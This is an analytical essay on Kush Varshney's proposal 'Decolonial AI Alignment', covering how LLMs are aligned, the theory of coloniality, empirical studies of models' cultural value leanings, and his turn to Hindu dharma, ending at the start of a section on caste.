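# Kush Varshney's "Decolonial AI Alignment": its critique of value alignment, its proposal and the responses

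## Alignment, coloniality and the first draft of September 2023

Decolonial AI alignment is a proposal by Kush Varshney, an engineer at IBM Research, for changing how large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get their values. LLMs learn to produce language from a very large body of text, and developers then train or steer them to behave according to chosen values, a step known as alignment. In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2024) argues that current alignment repeats a colonial practice, because colonial powers altered the beliefs and values of the peoples they ruled and AI companies now treat one set of values as correct for everyone who uses their models. He wants communities to tune models to their own values, using a framework from Hindu moral philosophy.

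Varshney trained as an electrical engineer and computer scientist. He works on responsible AI, developing algorithms and open-source toolkits that help data scientists reduce the social harms of their systems. His argument combines the engineering of alignment with a Latin American theory of colonial power and with Hindu ethics. Of these fields, only engineering is his profession, and he calls himself a layperson in moral philosophy and sociology.

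### How a language model gets its values

After its basic training, an LLM continues whatever text it receives, and the text it learned from includes courtesy, abuse, law and propaganda. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026), a law paper on discrimination by generative AI, contrasts this with older predictive systems, such as those for loan defaults, whose makers compiled labelled data for one task. Nobody curates an LLM's training text for a particular task, so a developer who wants particular behaviour has to intervene at one or more of about six points.

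The earliest way to control a model's behavior is to filter material out of its training data. Only the model's developer can do this, and it is the most expensive method, since any change to the data means training the whole model again.

The next step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample requests, and further training adjusts the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) until the model imitates those answers. Anyone who has the weights can do this, so outsiders can fine-tune an open model, whose weights anyone can download. The company behind a closed model decides whether customers may fine-tune it and how far. Retraining all the weights costs far less than building a model but still takes more examples and computing power than most application developers have. Varshney later based his own design on a cheaper variant, which trains only a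 small set of added weights called an adapter.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an LLM on comparisons between answers instead of example answers. Paid raters see two or more answers and mark the best. A second model learns to predict their choices as a score, and training then pushes the LLM towards answers that score highly. The company writes the raters' guidelines, so the ratings reflect its values. Varshney says most application developers cannot use the method, because it needs a great many human judgements and the infrastructure to collect them. The raters may also be poorly paid. Tacheva and Ramasubramanian (2023), in *AI Empire*, report that contractors in Kenya did most of the human guidance for ChatGPT at under $2 an hour. The Time investigation they cite covered work to make ChatGPT less toxic, so the figure may not hold for all the feedback work.

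In AI alignment, a constitution is a written statement of principles that a developer uses in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in 2022. A model judges answers against the principles, and its judgements replace many of the human ones. This saves labour, but it still requires access to the weights and an expensive round of training, and the company chooses the principles.

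The last two methods do not change the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Application developers can usually write one themselves at almost no initial cost, though the model has to process the instructions again with every request. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks some of them. Filters are cheap to run, but in Varshney's view they offer communities little, because the available ones follow general lists of harms that a community cannot rewrite.

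Methods that change a model more deeply generally cost more. The companies control the most expensive ones, which form the model's dispositions, while an outsider with a small budget can mostly only add instructions. This is less true of open models, which is why they matter so much to the later versions of Varshney's argument.

### What coloniality means

The charge that alignment is colonial rests on a distinction between colonialism and coloniality, which Maldonado-Torres states in its standard form in *On the Coloniality of Being*. Colonialism is a political and economic relation in which the sovereignty of one people rests on the power of another nation. Coloniality is the long-standing patterns of power that grew out of colonialism and still define culture, labour and the production of knowledge after the colonial administrators have left, so the charge does not imply that AI companies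 govern territory. These patterns persist in books, criteria for academic performance, common sense and people's images of themselves. For Maldonado-Torres, coloniality is more than the residue of just any colonial relation, a restriction that looser uses of the word tend to drop. It arose in the conquest of the Americas, which tied capitalism to a ranking of peoples by race.

Theorists divide coloniality by what it affects. The coloniality of power concerns exploitation and domination, and the coloniality of being concerns lived experience. Varshney's argument relies on the coloniality of knowledge, which is the effect of colonisation on what counts as knowledge and who can produce it.

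In *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality*, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano (2007) describes how that effect came about. In his account, the colonisers first repressed the beliefs, images and above all the "modes of knowing" of the peoples they conquered, while taking over whatever knowledge they found useful, for instance in mining and agriculture. They then imposed their own beliefs and forms of expression, which kept order once open repression had eased. At first they kept their own ways of producing knowledge out of reach. Later they taught them partially and selectively, to draw some of the colonised into the institutions of power. By then European culture had become attractive because it gave access to power, and it became a universal model against which people measured every other culture.

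The damage differed by region. Quijano writes that conquest in the Americas reduced high cultures to illiterate peasant ones and left the survivors only the rulers' forms of expression. In Asia and the Middle East, the high cultures survived in a subordinate position, and even their own members saw them that way. African art kept its forms, but Western artists drew on it for inspiration without granting it equal rank as a mode of expression. The African case comes close to Varshney's complaint that alignment has no place for moral knowledge held in story, ritual or image.

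Varshney can use only part of Quijano's theory. Quijano's history includes forced labour and, by his count, about 65 million deaths in the Americas in under fifty years. Nothing in the training of a chatbot resembles this. The comparison has to rest on the later part of that history, in which one culture's standards become everybody's through usefulness and prestige, with little need for force.

### Decolonial work on AI

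Others had applied these ideas to AI before Varshney. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020), written by two researchers at the AI company DeepMind and one at Oxford, sorts the harms of algorithms into three forms. Algorithmic oppression extends the subordination of one social group through automated systems, as when hate-speech detectors classify Black and queer vernacular as toxic. Algorithmic exploitation takes unfair advantage of people for an industry's benefit, as with the low-paid workers who label training data. In another example, the consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested election tools in Nigeria and Kenya that it planned to use in Britain and the United States, partly because data protection law was weaker in the two African countries. Algorithmic dispossession concentrates power and rights in a minority, as when a few rich countries write the ethics guidelines for everyone.

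The three forms overlap. A Boston Review essay restating the framework gives the flagging of queer slang as an example of dispossession, while the 2020 paper classed nearly the same case as oppression. The example matters for alignment under either label because such a filter imposes one group's sense of acceptable speech on another.

Mohamed and colleagues also took the terms metropole and periphery, meaning a ruling centre and the places subject to it, from dependency theory, which ties present underdevelopment to colonial history. They suggested that technology corporations could count as metropoles, with civil society and consumers at the periphery. Varshney used "metropole" for companies that fix the values of closed models. Their 2020 paper warns that such pairs, used carelessly, reduce lived experience to "West and the rest", and Varshney kept less of this caution.

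They proposed tactics more than designs: technical researchers should examine the assumptions in their own work as they go, centres should learn from peripheries (which they call reverse tutelage), and the communities that live with a system should be able to contest and reverse it. They discussed alignment in a short passage under the heading of AI safety, where they asked whose values and goals a system represents and who has the power to put them there. Varshney's statement that earlier decolonial work had "not engaged much" with alignment is therefore fair, though they had already raised the question he answered at length.

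The published paper places that answer next to a list from Tacheva and Ramasubramanian, who describe AI as an empire in the sense of a worldwide network of firms, states and infrastructures. They name five mechanisms by which it keeps control:

- Extractivism is the taking of data, labour and minerals for profit.
- Automation hands decisions such as eligibility for welfare to systems that people wrongly suppose to be objective.
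- Essentialism reduces varied groups of people to a few fixed, measurable traits. Varshney calls it sociological essentialism.
- Surveillance watches whole populations, the marginalised most closely.
- Containment confines or excludes people treated as surplus, for instance by cutting off internet access during protests.

Varshney adds moral absolutism as a sixth mechanism, the treatment of one set of values as correct for everyone in every context. It is close to essentialism, and his conclusion calls it "ethical essentialism", but essentialism misdescribes people, whereas moral absolutism prescribes what is right for them or for the machines that serve them. A company could describe every culture accurately, pay its raters well and mine nothing, and still impose a single moral code on everyone. The sixth mechanism therefore does not reduce to the complaints about labour and resources that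 dominate popular comparisons of AI firms to empires. In an interview with The Intercept (2026), for example, the journalist Karen Hao likened AI firms to empires that gain economic might by exploiting labour.

Varshney takes his list from Tacheva and Ramasubramanian but disagrees with them about what to do. He wants to build something, while they put their hope in collective resistance, such as the 2023 vote by African content moderators to form a union. They hold that nobody can reform generative AI or make it fair, because it was built on oppression from the start.

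### The first draft and the revisions

He posted the first draft on 10 September 2023, three months before *AI Empire* appeared. It made three proposals.

The first proposal was to change the base moral philosophy of alignment from Western philosophy to dharma, the Hindu idea of right conduct or duty, part of which depends on a person's role and situation. The second was to let conflicting values coexist in alignment technology and leave room for people to argue over them. Standard RLHF instead compresses the raters' judgements into a single score, so a principled disagreement between two raters looks the same as an error by one of them. The third was to accept art and story as sources of values. Raters' guidelines and constitutions consist of explicit instructions, while Hindu tradition conveys much of its morality through epics, painting and dance.

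The first two proposals are in tension. If dharma becomes the base for everyone, one tradition again supplies the foundation for every community, including those that never asked for it. Varshney could reply that dharma is unusual in allowing different duties in different contexts. But that is itself a claim within one moral philosophy, and a community with a strict universal code would have reason to reject it.

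The revision of 22 January 2024 eased the problem by changing the order of the argument. It replaced the three proposals with three kinds of openness, adapted from a 2020 report on open science by Leslie Chan and colleagues for the Canadian Commission for UNESCO. Openness of models means that application developers may retune a model to their users' norms. Openness to society means that values come from the communities in which the model will operate. Openness to excluded knowledges means that values may take forms other than commandments. Only then does the revision introduce Hindu philosophy, as an approach that meets these requirements. The third kind of openness continues the earlier proposal about art and story, and the second includes much of the proposal about argument. The first is new, since none of the original proposals concerned access to a model's weights. Its addition shifted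 the emphasis from which philosophy should guide alignment towards who can change a model.

The January revision also added a statement of Varshney's own position and a system design in which an orchestrator component chooses among adapters according to context. A further revision followed on 2 May 2024, and the AIES conference (on AI, ethics and society) published the paper in its proceedings on 16 October 2024. Across these versions, Varshney also revised his treatment of Hindutva, the Hindu nationalist movement.

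The statement of position is unusually personal for a computer science paper. Varshney grew up Hindu in the United States, where children on the school bus asked him whether he was Christian or Jewish and, when he said neither, whether he was Catholic. His parents left India around 1970, and he suspects his Hinduism is stuck at about that date. He keeps a vegetarian diet and family rituals, has studied the Hindu epics with a Sanskrit scholar, and says his religion is in no way political. He describes himself professionally as "a tempered radical, not an activist". He says he pressed his employer to use its contracts to prohibit suppliers of human feedback data from exploiting their workers. He also accepts the label of technological solutionist, which critics of the industry generally use disapprovingly.

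Varshney also discloses that his employer, IBM, belongs to the AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI. The first of his three kinds of openness happens to suit IBM's commercial position. That is a reason to ask whether open models serve communities as well as they serve the companies that release them, though it does not count against his argument.

Varshney writes that some readers of an earlier draft found it unacademic and polemical, while others saw no commitment to dismantling power. He attributes both reactions to his unusual position between engineering and critical theory. That may explain why the complaints arose, but it does not answer the second one, which is close to Tacheva and Ramasubramanian's view of reform. An adapter changes how a model behaves, but the base model still comes from an organisation rich enough to train it.

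## The 2024 argument that alignment is colonial, and the evidence since

The published paper argues from two premises. The first, which is close to a definition, is that a powerful provider's alignment is colonial if the provider treats its own Western ethics as universally correct, leaves no room for moral variety and marginalizes other ways of thinking about right and wrong. The second is the empirical claim that the companies behind the leading closed models do all of this. Varshney concludes that these companies behave as metropoles.

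The factual premise needs the most support. Companies advertise values that are hard to oppose, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Varshney argues that these are too general to settle anything ("Helpful to whom? Harmless to whom?"), so somebody has to fill in the detail. He makes three criticisms of how companies do this: they sell closed models whose values users cannot change, they start from Western theories that look for universal rules, and they accept values only as explicit instructions.

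### What customers can change in a closed model

Varshney anticipates the objection that OpenAI already lets customers build "GPTs", versions of ChatGPT that follow the customer's instructions, and share them in a store. He calls this superficial and compares it to the Hindu reform movements of the colonial period, which in his view revived the tradition only within a framework the colonisers had set. A custom GPT adds instructions on top of moral training that the customer cannot change. Fine-tuning could change it, he writes, but the metropoles do not allow that.

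This was too strong even in 2023, because OpenAI began selling fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, in August of that year. Varshney cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues to show that fine-tuning can undo alignment, and they ran part of it on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service. He could still fairly have made the weaker charge that the company decides what to permit. OpenAI screened customers' training data against its safety rules and kept the weights, so a community could retune the model only towards values that the company found acceptable.

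Whether instructions alone are superficial depends on the value. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest intervention that would shift each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values in two small open models. A prompt was enough for six of the ten in Meta's Llama 3.2 and seven in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but not for tradition in either model. Shifting tradition took further training in Llama, and in Qwen they classed it as a value that only new pre-training would shift. This is a problem for communities that want a model to respect tradition but can only prompt it.

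Prompts also work less well in some languages. In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024), Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 moral dilemmas together with an explicit policy for resolving them, such as putting loyalty before impartiality. The models' answers mostly followed the policy in English. They followed it least in Hindi and Swahili, where the models' own leanings were visible in the answers. These are old models, but the result suggests that customising models through prompts works best for English speakers.

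### Universal rules in theory and in training

Varshney argues that companies start from deontology, consequentialism or virtue ethics, which judge conduct by duties, outcomes and character respectively. He says all three look for answers that hold for everyone. This overstates how uniform Western ethics is. Varshney himself names Bernard Williams as an exception in a footnote, and Western particularists deny that any general principle can resolve every moral conflict.

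Varshney also quotes Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, who wrote in 2020 that designing AI around a single moral doctrine would impose values on people who reject them and "could ultimately lead to forms of domination". This supports the premise that imposing one doctrine would be wrong, but Varshney still has to show that companies do so. He looks for evidence in their training methods.

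On RLHF, he writes that the usual optimisation schemes are "not robust to non-universal value systems". For this he cites *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), which supports only part of the claim. Their subject is preferences that are noisy or that run in a circle. Suppose three communities rank answers A, B and C differently:

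- The first prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Three communities can each rank answers A, B and C consistently, while two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Standard RLHF gives each answer a single score, and no three scores can satisfy A > B > C > A. Pooling coherent moral systems can therefore produce a collective preference that standard RLHF misrepresents.

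Swamy and colleagues replace the score with comparisons between two versions of a model, and look for a version to which no other is preferred more than half the time. In this example, that version would give A, B and C equally often. They tested the method on simulated control tasks, not moral questions. It would not satisfy Varshney either, because every community would get the same mixture of answers, and he wants each to get its own answer.

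Constitutions offer better evidence for the charge, because outsiders can read them. Varshney objects that Anthropic's constitution for Claude includes the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which he considers an example of moral universalism and open to the charge of coloniality. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) traced the sources of the 2023 version. Anthropic used most of the Declaration's first 27 articles, parts of Apple's terms of service, and most of the rules that DeepMind had written for its Sparrow chatbot. It turned them into short commands for the model that judges answers. One command, reprinted in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025), tells the model to favour the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

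Varshney does not mention that the same constitution had principles about non-Western perspectives. One was to choose the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people from "a less industrialized, rich, or capitalistic nation or culture". Gulf News reported a similar one about non-Western cultural traditions. Anthropic had evidently noticed that its values might not suit everyone, but these principles were only about avoiding offence and included no moral ideas from the traditions they mentioned.

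Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told VentureBeat that the company chose principles like those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because they "enjoy broad agreement and were created in a participatory way". This is partly right, since no state voted against the Declaration in 1948, but most of Africa was then under colonial rule and had no vote.

Anthropic replaced this constitution in January 2026. The new one, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Otherwise it gives reasons and relies on the model's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, quotes a passage in which the company hopes that people "across ethical traditions" would recognise Claude's conduct as sensible and "culturally savvy", and cares more about ethical practice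 than about theory. It is hard to describe this as imposing a single Western theory. Anthropic also says that some of its models for specialised uses do not fully fit the constitution, so the company varies its models' values by context, though it chooses the contexts itself.

The new version is arguably worse on the question of who decides. Beltoft and colleagues point out that the 2023 text drew on outside documents with some authority of their own, whereas the 2026 text contains its own justification and resembles an internal company guideline. They call the result illegitimate. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, also complains that Anthropic is moulding Claude to its creators' notions of goodness. But the Board proposes a bill of rights, which would bring back the kind of universal standard Varshney distrusts.

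Anthropic has sought public input on a chatbot's rules once, in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules or add their own. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, which the organisers reduced to 75 principles. *AI Governance and Accountability* (2024) reports an overlap of roughly half between this public constitution and the company's own.

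Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution, and the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on several measures. But Peter and Devlin (2025) report in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that the company adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. The participants could only advise. They also all came from one rich Western country, so adopting all 75 principles would still have left most of Claude's users without a say.

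### Stories and commandments

The third charge concerns the form in which values reach a model. All the alignment work Varshney knew of at these companies began with explicit instructions, either to workers or in training data. He contrasts such rules with stories from which the listener draws a lesson. A model could process paintings and still get its morals from a list of rules, so his point is not that models should handle more images and sound.

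Fine-tuning can change a model's stances even when the training data is not a moral code. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four unaligned base models on two public datasets: WildChat, which holds real conversations between people and chatbots, and Alpaca, which holds machine-written examples of everyday tasks. During training they tracked the models' stances on 550 questions about contested topics. Both datasets changed the stances. In a small Llama 3 model, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, and the shift was nearly complete after a tenth of the training. Alpaca left the probability of a neutral stance almost unchanged and raised that of a supportive stance by 0.15.

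The models learned these values from examples, without anyone stating them as rules. Companies could therefore use a community's stories, so the charge that alignment is colonial applies more to their choices than to their tools.

Anthropic has since trained models on stories about AIs that behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues report that this improved the behavior of older Claude models, as did training on documents about the constitution. Training directly on cases like those in a test raised scores on that test but did not improve results on separate audits. These results support Varshney's view that stories can teach morality, perhaps better than drill can. They answer only half of his complaint, because Anthropic decided what counted as behaving well before it used any stories, whereas in the traditions he has in mind, values come from the stories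 themselves.

### Whose values the models express

Varshney supported his claim of a Western lean with early measurements. Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with opinion surveys from many countries. Hämmerl and colleagues, in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2022), compared the moral leanings of multilingual and single-language models. Tao and colleagues, in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), then gave five GPT models ten questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll of people's beliefs. The models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

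Newer studies mostly find the same lean, with complications. In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 the 55 survey questions on which countries disagree most and compared its answers with those of 90 countries. Its answers correlated most with Germany's (0.86) and least with Libya's (0.28), and the United States ranked only 14th. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, Claude's position fell outside the range of country averages. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, it answered 10 out of 10, while the most permissive country averaged 9.02.

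The study's divisive questions exaggerate the distance, since Claude would probably look more ordinary on questions where countries agree. Pourdavood's explanation is still plausible, because a principle such as "choose the response that is least discriminatory" sets no limit, and a model that applies it consistently ends up at the end of the scale. But Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025, so the study cannot show the effect of the 2026 constitution.

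Pourdavood also rewrote the questions as requests for personal advice, such as one from a father whose son has just come out as gay. In about three-quarters of cases, adding a sentence that named the writer's country did not change the position the advice implied. By contrast, *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) reports that declaring a country had a large effect on all three models it audited. The two studies differ in their models, questions and scoring, and nobody has yet reconciled their results.

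That audit covered ten countries and 840 responses to personal dilemmas. The models' advice was more individualist than the local population by 0.76 points on average, by 0.82 in India and by 1.85 in Nigeria. In Japan the advice was less individualist than the population, and it fitted an old stereotype of the country better than it fitted people's current survey answers.

In the largest study, Zhang and colleagues put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with about 95,000 human survey profiles. Most models were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi came closest to the same human type as OpenAI's models, so "Western" describes the pattern poorly. People of this type score high on stimulation, power and self-direction and make up about a tenth of respondents.

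The surveys may be part of the problem. Tao and colleagues warned that survey answers predict people's behaviour to some extent but may not predict a model's behaviour in ordinary conversation. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) goes further and attributes the Western finding mainly to the survey used, ten questions in English. Three Chinese-made Qwen models landed in the same half of the cultural map as the Western models. AceGPT, a model tuned on Arabic text, gave answers too irregular to place on the map.

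These results are evidence against a simple link between the language of the training data and a model's values. They do not show that the lean is an artefact, because the Qwen models may have learned much of it from English text. Models' answers to Pourdavood's advice questions, which did not use the survey format, were also strongly liberal.

### Before and after alignment

These comparisons don't show that alignment causes the lean, because a finished model reflects both its initial and later training. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the lean to deliberate design choices as well as to data. Testing that claim requires comparing the same model before and after alignment.

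Bhatia and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning sets most of a model's expressed values, while preference training such as RLHF rarely changes them. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values, so the model has little to learn from the difference. When the researchers built a dataset whose paired answers differed in values, preference training changed the models' values too. Varshney's criticism of RLHF may therefore focus on the wrong stage of training, at least for open models trained on public data.

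The direction of the change varies by model. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where a person's preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, moved Llama and, slightly, Qwen towards allowing the preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the norm. Both groups include a Chinese model and a Western one, so the developer's home country does not explain the split. Zhang and colleagues also found that early Llama models moved well off the direction of the human average, while Qwen moved almost straight towards it.

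Alignment more regularly narrows the range of models' answers. Zhang and colleagues compared three models, Bloom and two generations of Llama, before and after tuning, and each time the tuned version's answers were more tightly clustered. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every comparison, although the average differences were small. This evidence fits Varshney's complaint about lost moral variety better than it fits the claim that alignment makes models Western.

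### Western and colonial

Varshney moves easily between the claim that models lean Western and the claim that this lean is colonial, but the two claims need different evidence. If a Norwegian cooperative trained a model on its members' values for their own use, the model would be Western but not colonial. A Chinese company that fixed one moral code in a closed model and sold it across Africa would meet most of his definition without any Western content. His definition puts "Western" in brackets, which suggests that he would accept the second case as colonial.

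Surveys of models can therefore neither establish nor refute the colonial claim, which depends on who can change the values, what alternatives people have, and whether their own moral knowledge loses standing, as it did in the later part of Quijano's history. The evidence on the first point favours Varshney, since company staff led the writing of both constitutions and set aside nearly everything the public proposed. The last point is the most important and the least studied, and the studies above measured only models. To settle it, researchers would have to follow users for years and see whether, for example, Nigerians who ask chatbots for advice come to think less of what their elders tell them.

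Pourdavood's results also complicate the idea of alignment as an empire exporting its values. On most of the questions, no country holds Claude's position, and the American public is further from it than the German public is. A small group of people at a company seems to fit the role of metropole better than the West as a whole does.

Zhang and Lu (2026) argue in *Beyond Preference Aggregation* that colonial history has shaped people's preferences, so a model that matched every country's survey answers could still reproduce colonial hierarchies. This is a difficulty for any test that compares models with populations. The paper is conceptual and offers no measurements, but its historical premise is plausible. Varshney quotes the scholar Igboin, who holds that colonial rule led Africans to abandon traditional norms.

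The argument makes the colonial claim very hard to test. If people in Lagos reject a model's advice, that counts as evidence of imposition, and if they welcome it, that can count as evidence of how deep the imposition went. The argument also affects Varshney's remedy, because the values a community supplies for tuning a model have been shaped by the same history.

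## The turn to Hindu moral philosophy and the objections to it

Zhang and Lu argue that colonial history has shaped the values people hold today. If they are right, anyone who wants to decolonise alignment has reason to look for moral ideas older than colonial rule. Varshney finds them in Hinduism, which is his own religion, but he also gives philosophical reasons for the choice.

Hinduism has no single founder, book or creed. Varshney follows other writers in calling it open-source, by analogy with software that anyone may copy and change. In this analogy, the Vedas, the oldest scriptures, are the kernel, and later writers extend, revise or contradict them. He counts even the Cārvāka school, which rejects the Vedas outright, as part of the tradition. He also says that philosophers in pre-colonial India argued vigorously about dharma (right conduct or duty), and that one person could easily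 hold contradictory views about it.

His other two reasons are that Hindu duties depend on the person and the situation, and that people learn them mainly from stories. For example, a man in a dispute with his father looks for a father and son in the epics who faced something similar. He can extend the comparison to a teacher and student, or to a ruler and subject.

Ranganathan (2022) writes in *Hinduism, Belief and the Colonial Invention of Religion* that the British took "Hindu", a Persian word for Indian, and used it to label everything native to South Asia that was not Islam as one religion. In his view, they had actually found a long philosophical debate about dharma, which he defines as the right or the good. Calling it a religion removed it from moral philosophy, so it could no longer be used to criticize colonial rule.

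This gives Varshney an example of the coloniality of knowledge within ethics. It also makes Hinduism an awkward foundation, because Ranganathan holds that calling a position Hindu identifies its origin but not its content. If Hinduism is a debate, Varshney has chosen one side of it, the view that duties vary with context, as well as choosing the tradition.

Ranganathan finds four basic moral theories in the debate. Three of them, virtue ethics, consequentialism and deontology, are familiar in the West. The fourth, bhakti or yoga, starts from devotion to an ideal of sovereignty, and good results follow from practising it. Varshney also assigns Hindu schools to the three familiar theories. Yet when he criticises AI companies, he says all three involve seeking universal answers. Either some Hindu schools also seek universal answers, or holding one of these theories doesn't require seeking them.

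The two also disagree about method. Varshney recommends reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until they are consistent, as a "dharmic way" to reduce uncertainty about values. Ranganathan cites the same method, which the American philosopher John Rawls made famous, as an example of explaining things through one's own beliefs, a habit he considers the mechanism of colonialism. This criticism is so broad that it would apply to much of modern philosophy, and Varshney could reasonably reject it, but he relies on Ranganathan without mentioning the conflict.

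### Common and particular duties

Varshney builds his proposal on a traditional division of dharma into two kinds. Sādhāraṇa-dharma consists of duties common to everyone, such as not harming living beings (ahiṃsā) and telling the truth (satya). Viśeṣa-dharma consists of a particular person's duties, which depend on station, reputation, skill, family, relationships and other circumstances. For example, a soldier may believe in non-harm and still kill enemy soldiers in battle, and a doctor may believe in truthfulness and still lie to spare a patient a shock. He adds that some particular duties may be unrelated to the common ones.

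Varshney defines the common duties as "universally good", but he also writes that Hinduism has no desire to identify universal ethical principles. He cites Dhand's *The Dharma of Ethics, the Ethics of Dharma* (2002) for the second claim, though Dhand is more cautious. She finds that Hindu and Western assumptions differ, particularly about personal and social identity, but concludes that abandoning the idea of universal ethics for Hinduism "would be hasty", and she searches the epics for concepts parallel to Western ones. Varshney quotes her mainly on the differences, such as the need of unique individuals for "different particular dharmas". He also cites her for the view that the Hindu ideal treats favouring one's own children as selfish, which looks like a general rule of impartiality.

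In the *Yoga Sūtra*, a work of about the second century, Patañjali sets out five commitments called yama: non-harm, truthfulness, not depriving others of what they need, respect for personal boundaries, and not hoarding. Ranganathan calls yama a "universal obligation", and Patañjali writes that birth, place, time and circumstance do not limit it, which leaves no obvious exemption for the soldier. Ranganathan also traces Gandhi's politics of nonviolence to this text. If he is right, Indians used a universal duty from their own tradition against a colonial power, so universalism cannot be only a coloniser's tool.

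It therefore matters whether the common duties limit the particular ones, but Varshney does not settle the question. If the common duties were strict limits, the soldier could not kill, and if particular duties always took priority, the common ones would have no effect. The most plausible reading is that common duties hold unless there is a good enough reason to override them, but then someone has to decide which reasons are good enough.

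A story from the *Mahābhārata*, which Lipner (2019) uses to examine truth and dharma, offers some help. Kauśika, an ascetic, has vowed always to tell the truth. When bandits ask him which way some people have fled, he tells them, they kill the people, and Kauśika goes to hell. The god Kṛṣṇa, who tells the story, ranks not killing above not lying. The doctor's lie fits this pattern, because one common duty outweighs another. The exception does not depend on being a doctor, since a neighbour at the bedside might have to tell the same lie.

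The soldier's permission depends on his role, but that permission has limits. At the end of the epic's great war, the warrior Aśvatthāman slaughters his enemies in their sleep, and Kṛṣṇa curses him for his crimes. A follower of Varshney could build a theory of limits from such cases, but Varshney does not state one.

The gap weakens his criticism of the companies. He writes that existing lists of harms from language models, such as inciting violence, already capture the harms that sādhāraṇa-dharma forbids. He therefore accepts a layer of universal values close to the one companies use. But he objects to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Claude's first constitution because it is universalist, and he does not explain why non-harm is common to everyone while the Declaration's rights are colonial. Claude's 2026 constitution also has roughly the structure he describes, with a few absolute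 prohibitions and judgement for the rest. His remaining complaint is that companies decide how the common values apply.

### Relativism

If right and wrong depend on context and each community supplies its own values, it is unclear how an outsider could object to a community that wants a model to help it humiliate a minority. Varshney briefly mentions this worry and another, that models with few controls are dangerous. He answers the second by citing Bommasani and colleagues, who in his summary consider the added risk negligible. He then calls both kinds of argument "paternalistic" and says that decoloniality means dismantling them.

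This does not answer the charge of relativism. The added risk of open models depends on how much harm they make possible, whereas relativism concerns whether anyone may call it harm. "Paternalistic" fairly describes a company that will not let adults choose their own values, but not a member of a minority who fears what the neighbours would choose. Varshney cites a chapter by Veli Mitova on the relativism worry, *How to Decolonise Knowledge Without Too Much Relativism*, in a book on decolonisation in South Africa. The title suggests that Mitova shares his aim and is still concerned about relativism.

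Varshney's own argument also needs at least one universal principle. If imposing values on people who reject them is wrong only in some contexts, a company can reply that it is right in its own context. He could have used sādhāraṇa-dharma, the common duties, which communities may apply differently but may not discard. Many Western philosophers could accept this moderate pluralism. Someone would still have to judge when a community had discarded a duty such as non-harm, and Varshney does not assign that task to anyone.

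### The claim of uniqueness

In the January 2024 version, Varshney wrote that Hinduism, to the best of his knowledge, "uniquely satisfies" his requirements "among major and minor religions". In May he softened that passage but kept the word "uniquely" in his conclusion.

Varshney's claim needs a comparison with other traditions, and he offers little. He mentions several relational philosophies, including ubuntu in southern Africa and kapwa in the Philippines, and says that decolonial work on AI drawing on such ideas has not disrupted moral absolutism. That describes how AI researchers have used these traditions, which may contain more than the researchers drew on. Other candidates include the Talmud, whose rabbis preserved losing opinions beside winning ones and mixed law with stories, and Confucianism, whose thinkers assign duties by relationship and often teach through anecdotes.

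The breadth of the category also favors Hinduism in the comparison. The label "Hinduism" once covered nearly everything native to South Asia, so it includes more variety than the name of a single church. Varshney even counts Buddhism and Jainism among the knowledge systems that show Hinduism's openness, although most people now regard both as separate religions.

The order in which Varshney developed the argument is another reason for doubt. He chose dharma in the first draft and added the requirements in the first revision, so they were not an independent test of Hinduism. One of them, that developers may retune a model, concerns licences and access, and a religion can meet it only by analogy. The proposal also doesn't need Hinduism to be unique, since a Buddhist or Muslim community could tune a model to its own values either way. It would be enough that Hinduism shows a large moral tradition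 can last without a single code.

### Caste

Since viśeṣa-dharma depends partly on station and family, it raises the problem of caste, the ranking by birth that long determined people's occupations in India. Dalits are the groups below this ranking, whom others treated as untouchable. People can use an ethics based on station to tell a sweeper's son that sweeping is his duty and that wanting other work is a moral failing.

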